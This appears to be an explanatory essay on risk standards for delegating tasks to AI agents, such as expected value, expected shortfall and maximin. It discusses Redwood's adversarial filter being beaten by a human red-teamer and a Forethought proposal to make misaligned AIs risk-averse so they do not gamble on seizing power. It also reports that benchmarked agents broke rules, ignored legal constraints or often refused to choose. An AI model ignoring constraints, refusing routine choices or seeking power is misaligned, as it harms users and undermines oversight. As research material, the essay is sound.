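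| Chance of losing $10,000 or more | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | A |
| 99.9% quantile | $100 | $0 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | A |
| Worst outcome | $100 | $100,000 | A |

The quantile makes B look harmless because B's losses occur in fewer than 0.1% of actions. Among the worst 0.1% of actions, one in a hundred causes a $100,000 loss, so the expected shortfall is $100,000 ÷ 100 = $1,000.

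The quantile can also jump when a single action is added. Over 100 of agent B's actions, the chance of a loss is just under 0.1%, so the 99.9% quantile is $0. Over 101 actions it is $100,000. An operator could therefore divide a year's work into batches of 100 and truthfully report a quantile of $0 for every batch. Philippe Artzner and three colleagues argued in 1999 that a sound measure should never assign a combination more risk than the sum of its parts. Expected shortfall meets this requirement, but the quantile does not.

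R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to calculate expected shortfall without finding the worst outcomes first. For the worst fraction q of losses X, it is the smallest value that this expression can take as c varies:

c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / q

Here c is like money set aside for each action, and the rest is a penalty for losses that exceed it. With q at 0.1%, the best c for agent A is $100, which covers every loss, so there is no penalty. For agent B the best c is zero, and the penalty is $1 ÷ 0.001 = $1,000. A computer can search for the best c and set of safeguards at the same time, which makes the measure practical for planning.

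Expected shortfall depends on the fraction of worst actions it averages over. Over the worst 1% of actions, agents A and B both have an expected shortfall of $100. Over the worst 0.001%, A's is still $100, but B's is $100,000. If the fraction is 100%, expected shortfall equals the expected loss, and as the fraction shrinks toward zero, it approaches the worst outcome. People who disagree about whether to use the average or the worst case may therefore disagree only about which fraction to use. Expected shortfall is harder to estimate for a small fraction because it depends on rarer losses.

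### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. In such a setting, if the system starts making a new kind of mistake, its developers can collect examples and retrain it before the damage becomes serious. They don't have to anticipate every difficult case, so good average performance over a long period is enough.

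Christiano also gives a more formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

The shortfall per decision then shrinks as ρk/√T, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves it. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for simpler kinds of learning, but neural networks don't meet the conditions of those proofs. Christiano only argues that something similar should hold for them.

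An operator can lower the stakes by reducing either ρ or k. If a wrong refund costs at most $50 and the shop can correct the agent within 300 refunds, a new fault costs at most $15,000 before the correction. With agent B, the first failure costs $100,000, and retraining would come too late to prevent that loss. This is the best argument for considering more than the average.

Delegation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano points out that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Retraining helps only if someone can tell which decisions were bad.

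In high-stakes settings, developers want a system that avoids even one catastrophic failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to build one by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model continued stories, and a second model acted as a filter meant to remove continuations in which a character was injured. The filter reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was near the limit of what the team could measure. The team also hired people to find injuries that the filter missed, then trained the filter on those examples.

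The researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. Training on missed examples had not reduced the rate of random failures. One of them needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter rated it as almost certainly free of injuries. The models were small, so the experiment is weak evidence about what filters can do today. But it shows that a system can fail three times in 100,000 on ordinary inputs and still fail badly when someone spends an hour looking for failures.

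### What reliability scores leave out

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether AI agents are becoming more reliable as they become more capable. They ran 14 models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench. GAIA is a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service requests such as refunds and changed bookings. Each model attempted each task five times.

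Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but a combined reliability score rose only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. The score measures whether an agent gets the same results when it repeats a task, copes with faults and rewording, and states confidence that matches its results.

A measure called pass^k shows why accuracy is not enough. It is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of k attempts. If the chance of success on a task is p and attempts are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. Compare two agents that are both 90% accurate:

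| Agent | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every task | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The more common measure, pass@k, makes the unpredictable agent look better. An operator would usually prefer the predictable agent and assign the tasks it can't do to a person. But pass^k is still an average over tasks, and it counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures.

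For safety, Rabanser and colleagues do take severity into account. Another model checks each run for broken rules and rates the worst violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of violations)

The safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the severity of the violations. An agent that commits severe violations (severity 1) in 1% of runs scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and an agent that commits mild violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of runs gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare severe violations. They credit the practice of multiplying probability by severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who had argued against it.

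Much of this problem comes from the severity scale, which treats a severe violation as only four times as bad as a mild one. If leaking a customer database is 1,000 times as bad as a mild violation, the first agent's expected harm is 250 times the second's. So the tie comes mostly from miscalculating the average, and it would be an argument against using averages only if the severity ratings were realistic.

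The safety results also come from few runs. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of three. If all five attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome, the runs count as little more than 26 independent trials, and that upper bound rises to about 11%.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker now covers 15 agents and 24 months, but not more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

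The tracker also corrects two problems in the original study. First, the original consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, so four successes in five now score 0.36. Second, the agents could access some of GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the test.

Reliability still rises slowly after these corrections, partly because most models already handle technical faults almost perfectly, which leaves that part of the score little room to improve. The safety score can also hide differences in severity. Two agents on the leaderboard each score 0.98 and break a rule in 4% of runs, but the average severity of their violations is 0.55 for one and 0.29 for the other.

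### The case for expected value

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against maximin, arguing that it leads to absurd decisions and that people should maximize expected utility instead. Someone who followed maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash, and could never cross a street. Because the rule ignores probability, it would still favor agent B over a third agent that lost $100,001 once in a trillion actions and otherwise made no mistakes.

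Harsanyi was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Rawls reserved it for unusual situations in which people can't rely on probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and could face intolerable outcomes if they chose another option. A few decisions about AI agents fit this description, such as whether to let an agent delete the only copy of a hospital's records to save a few dollars in storage. The decision whether to use an agent to screen for cancer does not fit, because people care a great deal about the lives it could save.

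Maximin also needs a well-defined worst case, and an agent with access to email and a bank account rarely has one. If analysts count everything imaginable, every option may include a catastrophe, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If they count only plausible outcomes, they are using probability after all. Hard limits on the agent's payments help because they cap one kind of loss at a known amount.

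Refusing to delegate also costs money. Suppose a human clerk costs the shop $3 in wages per refund and loses $100 on 2% of refunds, for an average total of $5 per refund. Agent B costs $0.05 per refund to run and loses an average of $1. Over 120,000 refunds a year, B saves an average of $474,000. B would cost more than the clerk only if it caused at least six $100,000 losses in a year, which has about a 1 in 670 chance of happening. But if a single such loss would close the shop, B has about a 70% chance of closing it within the year.

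In the worst case, a clerk with the same bank login as the AI could also send $100,000 to the wrong account or steal it. A fair comparison includes the whole distribution of outcomes for both. People may still be the better choice for some jobs despite a higher average error rate, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

Harm from leaving an AI unused is easy to overlook because nobody caused it by acting. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, yet doctors systematically prefer the first, which does not kill anyone directly. Beckers and colleagues count patients as harmed if they die when the other treatment would have cured them, so the doctors'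 choice harms 16% of patients. By the same reasoning, a hospital that rejects a more accurate diagnostic system harms the patients that system would have saved.

Automation can also make averages more relevant by increasing the number of decisions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. The average gain is $125 a toss, not the $250 stated in the paper, and over 100 tosses the chance of losing money overall falls from 50% to about 7%. The risk falls this much only if the outcomes are independent. If a shared fault decides the result for 100 copies of one model, running them is closer to a single toss with stakes 100 times as high.

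Expected utility can also account for a loss that is large compared with what someone owns. If the value of money to an owner is its logarithm, the owner would pay about $1.00 per action to get rid of agent A's risk at every level of wealth in this table. For agent B, the amount depends heavily on wealth:

| Owner's total wealth | Most the owner would pay per action to remove B's risk |
|---|---|
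| $10 million | $1.01 |
| $1 million | $1.05 |
| $200,000 | $1.39 |
| $110,000 | $2.64 |
| $101,000 | $4.66 |

A company with $10 million has almost no reason to prefer A to B. The difference between them becomes large only when one failure would cost the owner nearly everything.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory between expected utility and maximin. In her risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. For an action with two outcomes, the value is

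worst outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected value. If r(p) is zero unless the better outcome is certain, the result is maximin. Expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% also fits, with r(p) equal to zero up to p = 99.9% and rising in a straight line to 1 after that.

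A common example of a cautious attitude is r(p) = p². It values agent A at −$100 + 0.99² × $100 = −$1.99, and agent B at −$2.00. Both risks count about twice as much as under expected value, but the two agents remain almost tied. An operator with this moderate caution would be more reluctant to use either agent but would have little reason to choose A. To prefer A strongly, the operator needs a function that rises very steeply near certainty, as expected shortfall does, or must care more about each extra dollar as losses grow.

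Buchak also asks how much risk people may take on someone else's behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her answer, the Risk Principle, which is that unless we know a person's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a carpool driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to go without.

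Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also deprive people of something they value. A client whose financial adviser invests too cautiously loses future income, and has grounds to complain. The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because being late does so little harm. If the passengers were on their way to a hospital, most people would want the driver to ask them. The principle is therefore a good default for an agent that can easily check with its user, but a poor one when delay or refusal does serious harm.

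### How cautious the agent itself should be

An operator's standard for delegation differs from an agent's attitude to risk in its own choices. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured this attitude by offering models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. GPT-4.1 would accept a sure payment of about 7.6 tokens in place of a 50% chance of 20. GPT-5.6 required about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in this test.

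Newer models mostly chose the option with the highest expected value, often ignoring details such as legal constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and paid more attention to context, while Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. All the bets had even odds, so the results don't show how these models treat a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster. An operator who wants an agent to be more cautious than expected-value maximization can't assume that it will be.

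Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to be risk-averse about resources they control themselves. The aim is to make a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing power. The suggested utility function for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

An AI with a risk-aversion parameter α of 0.01 per dollar would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources. But more risk aversion is not always safer, because an AI with a much higher α would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Forethought prefers this utility function to Buchak's kind of risk weighting partly because under it the AI's choices do not depend on how much it already has.

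This attitude would be disastrous for managing a customer's money. Under the same function with α at 0.01, agent B would pay up to about $98,800 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100,000, which is nearly maximin. The proposal therefore depends on keeping the AI's attitude to its own resources separate from how it handles other people's.

Early evidence suggests the separation may be imperfect. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models to have this attitude using a written description of a risk-averse character. In the Gemma models, the attitude carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. One Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favorable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

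### Looking at severity first

Regulators can give severity priority without adopting maximin. In what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be, and estimates its probability only if the severity exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of $10,000, agent B would get a full assessment and agent A would not. A regulator who started with probability would do the reverse. Starting with severity also saves effort, since probability is often the hardest part to estimate.

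Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implicitly works this way. The Act bans some uses outright and lists others as high-risk because of how badly they could affect people's rights. It considers probability afterward, when a provider can show that a listed system poses no significant risk in its actual use. Under a pure expected-harm standard, an extremely severe but very unlikely harm could fall into the lowest category.

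One of their main examples, the ban on police using real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places, is weaker than it looks. They cite the ban, which has exceptions, as a rule that considers only severity. But this surveillance intrudes on people's privacy every time police use it, so the harm is nearly certain as well as severe. A regulator who cared only about expected harm might ban it too.

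The Act also considers benefits, which maximin does not. It prohibits systems that infer emotions in the workplace but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act weighs a system's expected harm against its purpose, weighs the harm that regulation prevents against the cost of regulating, and uses severity to decide where to look first.

A severity threshold has its own flaw, because it misses harms that are small but frequent. Over 120,000 actions, agents A and B each lose $120,000 on average, but none of agent A's individual losses comes near $10,000. Gasiola and colleagues make a related point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. Regulators can account for frequent small harms by applying the threshold to the total harm over a year as well as to each event.

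### Which arguments succeed

Expected value is the right standard when the people who bear the losses can absorb them and the operator can correct the agent quickly. A large company choosing between agents A and B should take the one that is cheaper on average. Choosing the agent with the better worst case instead would gain the company almost nothing and could lose it the savings from delegation.

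The argument for a worst-case standard succeeds when one failure could do more damage than the people affected can absorb, before anyone has a chance to respond. Even then, it usually supports a limit on the probability of disaster or on expected shortfall rather than maximin. The limit has to cover a long period of use, because at 120,000 actions a year, agent B would meet a limit of one disaster in 10,000 actions and still cause about 120 disasters in a century.

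If nobody knows the probability of failure, an operator can use the highest expected loss among the plausible estimates. Beckers and colleagues list this rule among the alternatives to plain expected value. Suppose the shop thinks agent B fails somewhere between once in a million actions and once in 10,000. Its expected loss is between $0.10 and $10, so under this rule the shop should keep its $5 clerk for now. About 61,000 supervised refunds without a failure would bring the upper estimate below the clerk's cost. Agent B has only about a 54% chance of completing that many without a failure, so the shop may reject an agent that would have saved it money.

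The standard should also depend on who bears the loss. If agent B's $100,000 loss falls on a customer who owns $101,000, the customer's row of the wealth table applies, even if the company has $10 million. The company can correct this by compensating customers in full, which moves the loss to someone who can bear it. Compensation can't move the harm of a death or a leaked medical record, so the people at risk have a much stronger claim to a limit on the probability of harm, however much the company saves on average.
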